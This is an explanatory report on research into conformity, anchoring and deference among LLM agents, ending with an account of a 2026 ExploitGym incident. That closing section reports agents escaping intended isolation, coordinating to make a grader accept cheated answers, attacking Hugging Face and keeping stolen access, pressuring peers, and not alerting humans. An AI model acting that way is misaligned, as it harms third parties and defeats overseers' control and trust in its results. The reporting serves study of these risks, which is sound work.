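Unpredictability here is 20 points, the average of the last column. It can differ greatly from divergence. If visible counts made the same unappealing song a hit in every world, divergence would be high but unpredictability would be zero.

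Visible counts increased both measures in all 13 models. On average, divergence among agents was about nine times as high as among people under weak influence and about four times as high under strong influence. The ratio fell because ranking the songs raised divergence by a larger factor among people than among agents.

However, the ninefold figure exaggerates the difference in behaviour. Divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes in share, so a ninefold divergence corresponds to changes about three times as large. Divergence also rises steeply when a song with a tiny independent share becomes a hit, and the agents probably had more songs with tiny shares because their independent choices were already more concentrated on a few songs than people's were.

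The gap between models and people in unpredictability was smaller. Models that answer directly were more than twice as unpredictable as people on average, while reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

### The first thirty agents

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether early choices or intrinsic appeal better predicted a song's success. They correlated songs' shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among all later agents, and compared that correlation with the one between shares in the influence and independent worlds.

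| Population | Weak: appeal | Weak: first 30 | Strong: appeal | Strong: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models, average | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In 12 of 13 models under weak influence (all except GPT-5) and in all 13 under strong influence, the first 30 agents predicted later agents' choices better than the 1,440 agents in the independent world did. This is good evidence that later agents followed the early ones, because without any influence, 30 agents would be a much noisier guide to a model's preferences than 1,440. In Gemma 3 4B's strong-influence worlds, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly.

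Reasoning models were less affected overall. Models that answer directly diverged from their independent choices 2.4 times as far as reasoning models did under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Models with higher scores on a general index of ability also diverged less (rank correlation −0.85 under strong influence). GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with a low score, diverged about as much as the models that answer directly. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show that reasoning itself reduces the influence. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned songs' popularity in its written reasoning in every log.

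A population can recover from a poor start if later agents return to the songs they would have chosen alone. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. Among people, later choices matched intrinsic appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among agents, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The agents might still have recovered in longer runs.

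The human comparison is only qualitative because the two experiments differed in more than who took part:

- People listened to songs by unknown bands, while agents read the lyrics of generated ones.
- People downloaded songs for themselves, while agents recommended songs to others.
- People chose how many songs to sample, while agents had to pick exactly four. When agents could pick twelve, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained.
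- In the weak-influence condition, people saw a grid of songs and agents saw a list.

People strongly favoured songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, while most models chose almost evenly from the whole list. Part of the human effect under strong influence may therefore come from songs' positions in the ranking rather than from trust in other people's choices. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same songs and the same task.

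### Following a visible majority

Because songs differ in appeal, the Music Lab design can't isolate the influence of a majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead used two opinions with meaningless names, "k" and "z". At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the list omitted the chosen agent's own opinion, so the experiment measures how agents follow others when they have no earlier position to defend.

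One formula fitted nine of the ten models well. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\bigr]$$

where $m$ is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The number $\beta$, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% hold the first opinion, $m$ is 0.2. At $\beta = 1$ an agent then picks the first opinion 60% of the time, which merely reproduces the split. At $\beta = 3$ it does so 77% of the time, so the majority grows.

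Larger groups need a stronger force to reach unanimity. At $\beta = 2$, an agent that sees everyone else agree still picks the other opinion 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 agents therefore has about one dissenter at a time on average, and often none, while a group of 1,000 has about 18. The expected number of dissenters falls below one when $\beta$ exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

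In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Most models also followed the majority less strongly as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues therefore estimated a critical group size for each model, beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its critical size at 1,000, the largest group tested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

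A group above its critical size may still agree almost completely. At $\beta = 2$, a group of 1,000 would settle at about 98% on one side, which is still a failure to coordinate under the study's definition. De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain (about 200). The comparison is loose, because reading a list of letters requires no relationships. De Marzo told Dolan that the results are not evidence that agents can already collaborate on complex tasks (*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026).

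### Majorities against a model's own preference

Most real choices are not neutral. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about subjects such as environmental policy and social justice. They added a number $h$ to the formula for the model's own preference between the two:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\bigr\}$$

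Suppose $\beta = 2$, and 90% of agents start with the opinion that the model disfavours, so $m = -0.8$. With a weak preference, $h = 0.2$, an agent picks the favoured opinion only 8% of the time, so most of the group keeps the disfavoured one. With a stronger preference, $h = 0.6$, an agent picks the favoured opinion 31% of the time. The disfavoured majority then shrinks, and each further agent becomes more likely to pick the favoured opinion, until the group has switched. At this value of $\beta$, a group can become trapped in the disfavoured opinion if $h$ is below about 0.27.

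Groups of 50 agents behaved as the formula predicts. When Gemma 3 27B's agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification. When 90% started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model's agents always ended up favouring renewable energy. More than 60% of Gemma's opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can become trapped, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

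De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group "misaligned" because it has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, not because the opinion is wrong or harmful.

The researchers also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In one run on the gender question, the group of 50 switched sides and kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. The paper concludes that small numbers of such agents can tip a population, but this run used 35, or 41% of all agents present. On the renewable-energy question, one group returned to its original opinion even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

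### When a larger group makes the opposite choice

The agents in these experiments saw the whole group, whereas those in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) meet only in pairs. In each round of its "naming game", two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a memory of its last five rounds and no information about the wider population.

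To simulate large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory. The simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities. Running the models directly gave closely matching results.

A group's choice did not always match its members' initial preference. Llama 3.1 prefers "straight" to "gay" when it has no memory of earlier rounds, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Smaller groups did not show this reversal. After the first round, an agent's choices depend on how it responds to the rounds it remembers. For this word pair, those responses must favour "gay" strongly enough to overcome the initial lead of "straight".

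Interaction can also create a preference that no single agent has. GPT-4o is neutral between "White" and "African" at the start, but its groups chose "African" more often as they grew:

| Number of agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches can fill most agents' memories with the same word, so either word can win. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and the model's systematic response to its memories determines the outcome. The group size at which the winning word became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer may therefore see different results with five agents than with fifty, even if the model and task are the same. For two of Llama's eleven word pairs, large groups often failed to agree.

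The Music Lab worlds, by contrast, stayed unpredictable with 720 agents, probably because every later agent sees a running count that includes the first few recommendations. In the naming game, an early choice reaches one partner directly and drops out of that partner's memory after five more rounds. A large population therefore reduces the effect of chance early choices only if the agents don't all see the same record of them.

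### Wording that adds up over thirty rounds

A small effect of wording can also grow through repetition. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their belief in a claim after reading a peer's estimate. The peer's number stayed the same while the message around it took one of four forms:

- **Neutral:** the peer states an estimate.
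- **Confident:** the peer seems highly confident and is "certain about this one".
- **Hesitant:** the peer seems unsure and is "just guessing".
- **Longer neutral:** the peer states an estimate in a wordier message.

Dhayalkar turned these measurements into a rule for each model and ran the rules in populations of 10,000 simulated agents. In each of 30 rounds, every agent read one neighbour's estimate and updated its own. The populations had the same networks, starting beliefs and sequence of encounters, and differed only in wording. The table shows the average final belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), across four claims.

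| Model | Neutral | Confident | Hesitant | Longer neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.946 | 0.777 | 0.958 | 0.953 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.904 | 0.946 | 0.873 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.445 | 0.299 | 0.607 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.763 | 0.481 | 0.488 | 0.732 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.811 | 0.484 | 0.532 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.543 | 0.350 | 0.494 | 0.542 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.603 | 0.417 | 0.462 | 0.522 |
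| Gemma-2-9B | 0.626 | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.655 |

A wording that moves the average belief by 0.01 per round will move it by 0.30 over thirty rounds if the effect stays constant. Dhayalkar reports that wording effects too small to detect statistically in one exchange added up to large differences. A test of single replies could therefore miss these effects.

Confident wording lowered the final belief in seven of the eight models, perhaps because every agent used it, including those that doubted the claim. The longer neutral message usually gave results close to those of the short one, so how certain a message sounds seems to matter more than its length.

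No one has yet observed this accumulation in a population of real agents. The simulated agents followed fitted rules, and small errors in those rules could also add up over thirty rounds. Dhayalkar ran real groups, but with only 12 agents, 8 rounds and the neutral wording. Those runs confirm that a model's own drift can lead a group to a false belief. On two common myths, including the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, Gemma-3-4B's groups ended at an average belief of 0.79 and Llama's at 0.14.

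In these real groups, the shape of the network changed the final belief in the myths by at most 0.11, while the choice of model changed it by up to 0.82. This supports the paper's title for agents that exchange only estimates. The network's shape could matter more when one agent tries to persuade the rest and the others can pass on its message.

### Influence through intermediaries

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports experiments on simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. One agent, the persuader, argued for a policy and never changed its position. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second persuader argued against the policy. The other agents read a feed, then posted, commented, liked or reposted. After each of ten rounds, the experimenters measured every agent's opinion from the probabilities it gave to seven possible answers.

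The study counted how often an agent saw each persuader's own posts and how often it saw the same position relayed by another agent who shared it. It then estimated how far the agent's opinion moved with each additional exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the figures for runs with two persuaders, where a minus sign means a shift against the policy:

| Source of the message | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
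|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader in favour | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Persuader against | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Relayed, in favour | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Relayed, against | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

An agent saw about 50 posts from each persuader over ten rounds, so the direct shifts total between 0.16 and 0.26 in favour and between 0.22 and 0.32 against. Relayed messages usually had much weaker associations than direct ones. But in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed message against the policy had about as strong an association as one from the persuader, although nobody had instructed the relaying agent to persuade.

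These associations don't establish cause, because an agent's place in the network determined both its starting opinion and which messages it saw, and either could explain part of a shift. With only one persuader, many agents moved towards its position, but the number of messages they saw barely predicted how far they moved. The estimates for relayed influence are therefore tentative.

The network's density also seemed to affect how many agents moved towards a persuader. With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved clearly towards it, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest. With two persuaders, agents in the densest network moved towards the one in favour more often than agents in the sparser networks did. Results from one dense network aren't enough to establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to extend Dhayalkar's conclusion to every kind of network.

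With two persuaders, average opinions ended close to what the model would have said without any discussion, much as topic bias dominated in Brockers and colleagues' two-agent conversations. Agents announced a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages and a softer view in 12.4%, so someone who read only the posts would have missed much of the change in opinion.

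## Evidence from inside the models

Models often leave out their peers' influence when they explain their answers, so an agent's messages don't reliably show why it changed its answer. With an open model, researchers can intervene in the internal computation and see how the answer changes.

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called its internal state. A step called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the state at the last token determines the next word. Researchers use four main methods:

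- **Reading answer probabilities:** they end the prompt with the start of an answer, such as "The correct answer is (", and read the probability of each option.
- **Copying activity:** they run the same question with and without peers, then copy the internal state at one layer from one run into the other. If the original answer returns, that state carried the peers' influence.
- **Blocking attention:** they stop later tokens from drawing on the peers' messages, although the messages stay in the prompt.
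- **Adding a direction:** they subtract the average state without a cue from the average state with it. Adding the result, called a direction, imitates the cue, and removing it should cancel the cue's effect.

### Whether the answer precedes the explanation

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate, and compared them with copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. For replies in which an agent changed its answer, they went back to the point where the agent had read the round's messages but written nothing, and forced it to answer immediately. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the new answer in the agent's original reply.

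| Model | After reading peers | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes made in debate, the agent already leaned towards the new answer before it had written any reasoning. Among agents that kept their old answer, only 1% to 3% had leaned towards another one after reading, so the reasoning seldom reversed an early switch.

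For Qwen, Batra and colleagues also replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning about a different question. The gap between debate and reconsidering alone fell from 43 points to 5. They take this to show that unrelated reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But the gap shrank mostly because the rate for agents working alone rose to 48.0%. The rate in debate was still 52.6%, so many of those changes persisted when the reasoning was irrelevant.

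Models that reason at length may commit themselves later. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by generating over 200,000 alternative continuations of their reasoning. They found particular sentences that committed a model to agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. (These sentences are the "anchors" of the title, which has nothing to do with numerical anchoring.)

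If agents adopt each other's answers as they read them, their later agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right. Batra and colleagues had three agents debate questions on which they had initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, the agents were together equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone.

### The stated answer and the argument

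Batra and colleagues also showed agents only the final answer from a peer's message, or only the reasoning. They measured how much each version changed the odds that the agent would choose the peer's answer over its own previous one. In Qwen, the answer alone typically multiplied those odds by 1.8, the reasoning alone by 3.7, and the full message by 7.0. On a logarithmic scale, where the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up, the reasoning accounts for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects, and the answer for the rest. The reasoning's share is 60% in Gemma, and 66% in Llama on questions about values.

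The share attributed to the answer may be too low, because the experimenters removed only the line that stated it. An argument that ends by ruling out every other option still reveals the answer.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found that the bare answer mattered more than the argument for it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 questions on which it gave the correct answer a probability above 80% when alone. When three other models all argued for the same wrong answer, it favoured that answer 75.8% of the time. This fell to 5.3% when one of the three argued for the correct answer instead, and to 13.3% when that peer stated the correct answer without an argument. The bare answer thus achieved almost 90% of the reduction seen with an argument. This peer only had to support the answer the model already favoured when alone. Batra and colleagues measured how far peers move an agent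 away from its own answer, which may take more argument.

### Who seems to have written the message

In another test, Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's previous reply and a peer's reply without changing either text. Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent would give that text's answer by 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most. Agents therefore keep their opening positions partly because they give extra weight to a position that the prompt presents as their own.

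The format of the conversation can have a similar effect. Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user, the model itself or an outside tool. Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the peers' wrong arguments under each of these labels and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B favoured the wrong answer.

| Where the arguments appeared | Persuasive arguments | Deliberately weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
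| The user's message | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| The model's own earlier turns | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| A tool's output | 98.0% | 99.8% |

Some of the surrounding sentences also differed, so the markers may not explain the whole effect. But developers may make an agent far more compliant by passing it peers' messages as tool output instead of in the user's message.

Batra and colleagues also described a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Changing the status to professor multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Qwen's internal state distinguished professors from ordinary people fairly well, but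 the difference hardly affected its answers, so finding information inside a model is not enough to show that the model uses it.

### Where peers' influence enters

Batra and colleagues then blocked attention from all later tokens to the messages of peers who disagreed. They compared this with replacing those messages with neutral filler, which counts as removing 100% of the peers' influence. On this scale, blocking removed 132% of the influence in Llama, 117% in Gemma and 80% in Qwen. Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the others carry a running summary of the text that the block can't reach.

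Blocking only the last token, where the model selects its answer, removed 20% to 30% of peers' influence. Tokens between the messages and the answer had evidently picked up the influence and passed it on. Blocking part of the agent's own earlier reply instead increased peers' influence by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so that reply normally reduces their influence.

Kumarappan and Mujoo looked for the layers where peers influence the answer by copying the last token's internal state from a run without peers into a run with them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the peers lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.76 on average. Copying the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because later layers brought the influence back in. Copying it at layer 14 restored 0.29 of the lost probability, at layer 16 it restored 0.67, and from layer 18 onwards it restored nearly all of it. The influence therefore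 reaches the answer mostly between layers 14 and 18 of 32, and the range was the same in Mistral-7B. This experiment provides stronger evidence than the earlier comparison of internal activity under public and secret ballots, because it changes the activity and measures the effect on the answer.

How the influence changes the answer is less clear. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that peers suppress the model's normal reasoning rather than activate a special mechanism for agreeing. When they reset the 100 most affected features of the model's internal state to their usual values, the probability of the peers' answer fell by 21.9 points. The probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5 points, and the rest of that probability went to other wrong answers.

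### Pathways for irrelevant numbers

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured the influence of an anchor without looking inside the model. The study used six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and prompts made of four parts, one of which was the anchor. For each answer from 0% to 100%, it calculated the average effect of adding the anchor to every combination $S$ of the other three parts:

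$$\beta = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S}\bigl[\log P(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ and anchor}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid S)\bigr]$$

Higher anchors usually raised the models' estimates, but they didn't always raise the average of $\beta$. In GPT-Neo-125M, the estimates and the average often moved in opposite directions. This can happen because the average gives all 101 answers equal weight, so it measures whether the anchor made these answers more probable overall, not whether it moved probability from low numbers to high ones. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the internal mechanism.

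Owusu and colleagues looked for that mechanism in their slot-machine experiment. They scored each connection between a model's components by how much the irrelevant number changed it and how much that change helped the anchor's value compete with the correct answer. They then ran the prompt without the number, kept the highest-scoring connections as they were, and replaced all other activity with activity from the anchored run. The best method for choosing connections preserved 92% to 97% of the difference between the two runs, averaged over selections of different sizes. Choosing whole components preserved only 36% to 71%. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on routes through the model rather than on a few biased components, although choosing connections has an advantage in this test because it is a finer selection than choosing whole components.

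Low and high numbers mostly acted through the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections chosen using one kind of number worked nearly as well for the other. A remedy that weakens these connections might therefore work for both low and high numbers.

Further training could undo such a remedy. With low numbers, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model preserved 92% of the difference, but the top 5% of connections from its instruction-tuned version preserved only 29% when applied to the base model. The location of anchoring also varies between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* traced it to early layers, whereas Owusu and colleagues found it in the early layers of Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen.

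### Deference to a source and agreement with a user

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether models defer to sources and users in the same way. One prompt included a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In another, the user claimed to be a domain expert and endorsed the same answer. The note changed between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models.

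For each cue, they calculated a direction $v$, scaled to length 1, and removed it from the internal state $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The table shows how many percentage points this added to or took off the rate at which models followed the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Answer from a source | Answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
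| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to reduce deference to sources in any of these models, so training a model not to flatter users may leave it just as likely to defer to a false document. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did.

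A steering test supports the distinction. Kumar and Chopra isolated the difference between the source and user states and added it to the model's state without changing the prompt. Pushing a source's claim towards "user" removed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two cues in all three models, and pushing a user's claim towards "source" made the models follow it more. However, the prompts compared a "verified expert source" with a plain "user", so the difference may partly represent verification rather than the kind of speaker. A test with verified users and unverified sources could separate the two.

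The two original directions are nearly identical, which suggests that they share a large component representing any endorsement. Results from Kumar and Chopra also fit this. They built an authority direction from prompts with and without a source's endorsement. When they added it to GPT-OSS while a user repeatedly insisted on a false claim, the model gave in 91% of the time, up from 39%. Adding the same direction while four models answered trivia questions that mentioned no source made them abandon correct answers in 16% to 59% of cases at the strongest settings.

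Gemma-4 also followed false sources, but adding or removing its authority direction didn't reliably change its answers. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so the test couldn't distinguish the effects of the two directions.

### Explanations from training

During pretraining, the first stage of training, models learn to predict text written mostly by people. They may pick up anchoring and conformity at this stage by imitating human judgments. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the role of pretraining by swapping the instruction data that two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were later trained on. They scored 32 biases, including anchoring and framing. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same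 instruction data.

This is good evidence that pretraining shapes the biases, but the idea that models acquire them by imitating human text remains a conjecture. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, and Itzhak and colleagues did not vary how much biased human judgment the text contained.

A second explanation is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards agreeable answers. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred agreeable answers to correct ones at significant rates. It also describes how RLHF can make a model more agreeable if agreeable answers already tend to earn higher rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this account and describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational.

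Models' tendency to yield to peers is unlikely to come from RLHF. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in four model families, and the base models yielded at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the peers' arguments appeared in the model's own turns, Qwen2.5-7B yielded 92.0% of the time before instruction tuning and 37.9% after it. They credit RLHF with part of this improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of training on example answers, which is also part of instruction tuning.

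Later training can still make models more agreeable. Kumar and Chopra cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Nature*, 2026) in which training models to be warm could make them agree more with users' false beliefs. This result may not extend to agreement with peers, because agreeing with users and deferring to sources are partly separate inside models.

The third explanation is that training models to use the documents and tool results in their prompts teaches them to rely on such text too much. Kumar and Chopra suggest this, and it would explain why peers' arguments are so effective when presented as tool output. No experiment described here tests it. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model, one on documents that are always right and the other on documents that are often wrong, and then comparing how readily each copy follows a false document.

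### What small open models can show about the leading ones

All of these internal experiments used open models, because outside researchers can't inspect or change the internal states of closed ones. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) copied activity at the end of a line of verse to see whether it determined the rhyme in the next line. This changed the rhyme in 67% of cases for Gemma-3-27B, but in at most 1% for the 1-, 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions. Size wasn't the only factor, since the figure for Qwen3-32B was also 1%.

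The methods have limits even within one model. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Zhang and Nanda, who found that the results of copying activity varied substantially with the measure and procedure. Such an experiment shows that a piece of activity contributes to an answer under particular conditions, but it does not fully explain how the model reaches that answer.

Small models are still useful for finding effects that researchers can then test for in leading systems with prompts alone. Kumar and Chopra tested three closed models this way and found that a verified source greatly increased wrong answers in GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 but not in Gemini-3.1-Pro. Researchers could similarly present a peer's message to a closed model as tool output or as part of the user's message, or attribute it to the model itself. If the answers changed as they do in small models, that would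 show the effect extends to the larger model, but not that the same layers or pathways produce it. The model's developers could test that directly.

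## Observations of agents at work

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No experimenter had scripted the agents' behavior or planned to measure how they influenced one another.

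OpenAI then let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examine what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the messages and from the records of about 1,300 agents, which include their written reasoning. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. An agent with such a task posted the first message on the main shared board to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

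### How newcomers met the plan

Agents that arrived later found large projects under way, most of which aimed to make the test's automatic grader accept answers obtained by cheating. They often took a role in one of these projects without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. One wrote in its reasoning, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane."

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved when one of them reported the first successful intrusion and another repeated it. Participation then rose quickly to over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many dropped other projects to join. These agents were far more flexible than the deadlocked jurors in Ersoz's experiment, but nobody had assigned them a position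 to defend.

Being first gave no lasting advantage. Other agents had started a message board about five hours before the main one, but it was used far less. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. A second agent had the same idea about five hours later, and the practice spread from there. One agent that copied it reasoned that a mailbox would be easier to search than the crowded main list.

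### Leaders, rules and a shared mistake

About ten hours after the agent that started the main board sent its first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself, and the founder handed over its work and notes. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Its share fell as other agents began to direct the attack, including one that had just made a major breakthrough. Leading roles seem to have gone to agents with resources or results to offer.

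The agents also developed rules, using words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another's work. In one case, a shared file had disappeared and the agent in charge of it had gone silent. A teammate with a backup hesitated, because only the absent agent was supposed to change the file. It checked what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The absent agent later thanked it. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, then took their silence as consent.

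The group's biggest projects were based on a false belief that the grader would reject any answer the agents hadn't obtained in the intended way. Agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks within hours, and they could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI ran no such check. The belief came from their reading of the paper that describes ExploitGym, and established agents passed it on to new ones.

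The same group did correct other errors. After many agents reported counterexamples, the group dropped an early theory about why their systems were resetting. The belief about the grader was harder to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so the agents had great difficulty getting public evidence that could break the cascade.

### Persuading agents to give up their runs

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn something. The successor assigned recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. The recruiters argued that the results could help hundreds of others, and that an agent that had already seen its answer had little to lose by volunteering, because the group thought seeing the answer would disqualify it.

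One agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. After others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent had promised to run an experiment but then tried to delay it by two hours. When a peer told it to honour its commitment, the agent weighed a gut feeling against throwing away its budget, and decided in its reasoning that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

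These exchanges are the clearest evidence of pressure in the incident, because the agents expressed reluctance before they agreed. They are weaker evidence that agents acted against their own interests, since an agent that expects to fail gives up little by ending its run. Some agents also held back. The agent that had first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it, but called it off minutes before submitting because it decided the danger to its own task was too great. When another volunteer's run ended during a test, its peers warned everyone not to repeat the test.

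### Who objected

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. The first agent's recorded refusal was in its private reasoning, so other agents couldn't see it and treat that agent as an ally.

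A public objection did work in one case. An agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. But the first agent had asked for consent, so this doesn't show that an uninvited objection would have stopped the attack. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans to what others were doing, and none that did. Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead.

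### Peer pressure and its rivals

One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." Peer pressure may also have influenced many other agents, but several other explanations fit the same events.

The agents were very similar, since about 95% of those in the attack ran on one unreleased OpenAI model. If a single copy would join 90% of the time when shown the same reports but not how many others had joined, about 90% of the group would join even if the size of the majority had no effect. Agents invented message boards and mailboxes more than once, which shows that they could reach the same ideas separately. But the surge after the first successful intrusion suggests that they responded to one another's news. They may also have trusted peers like themselves more, as models did in experiments with group labels.

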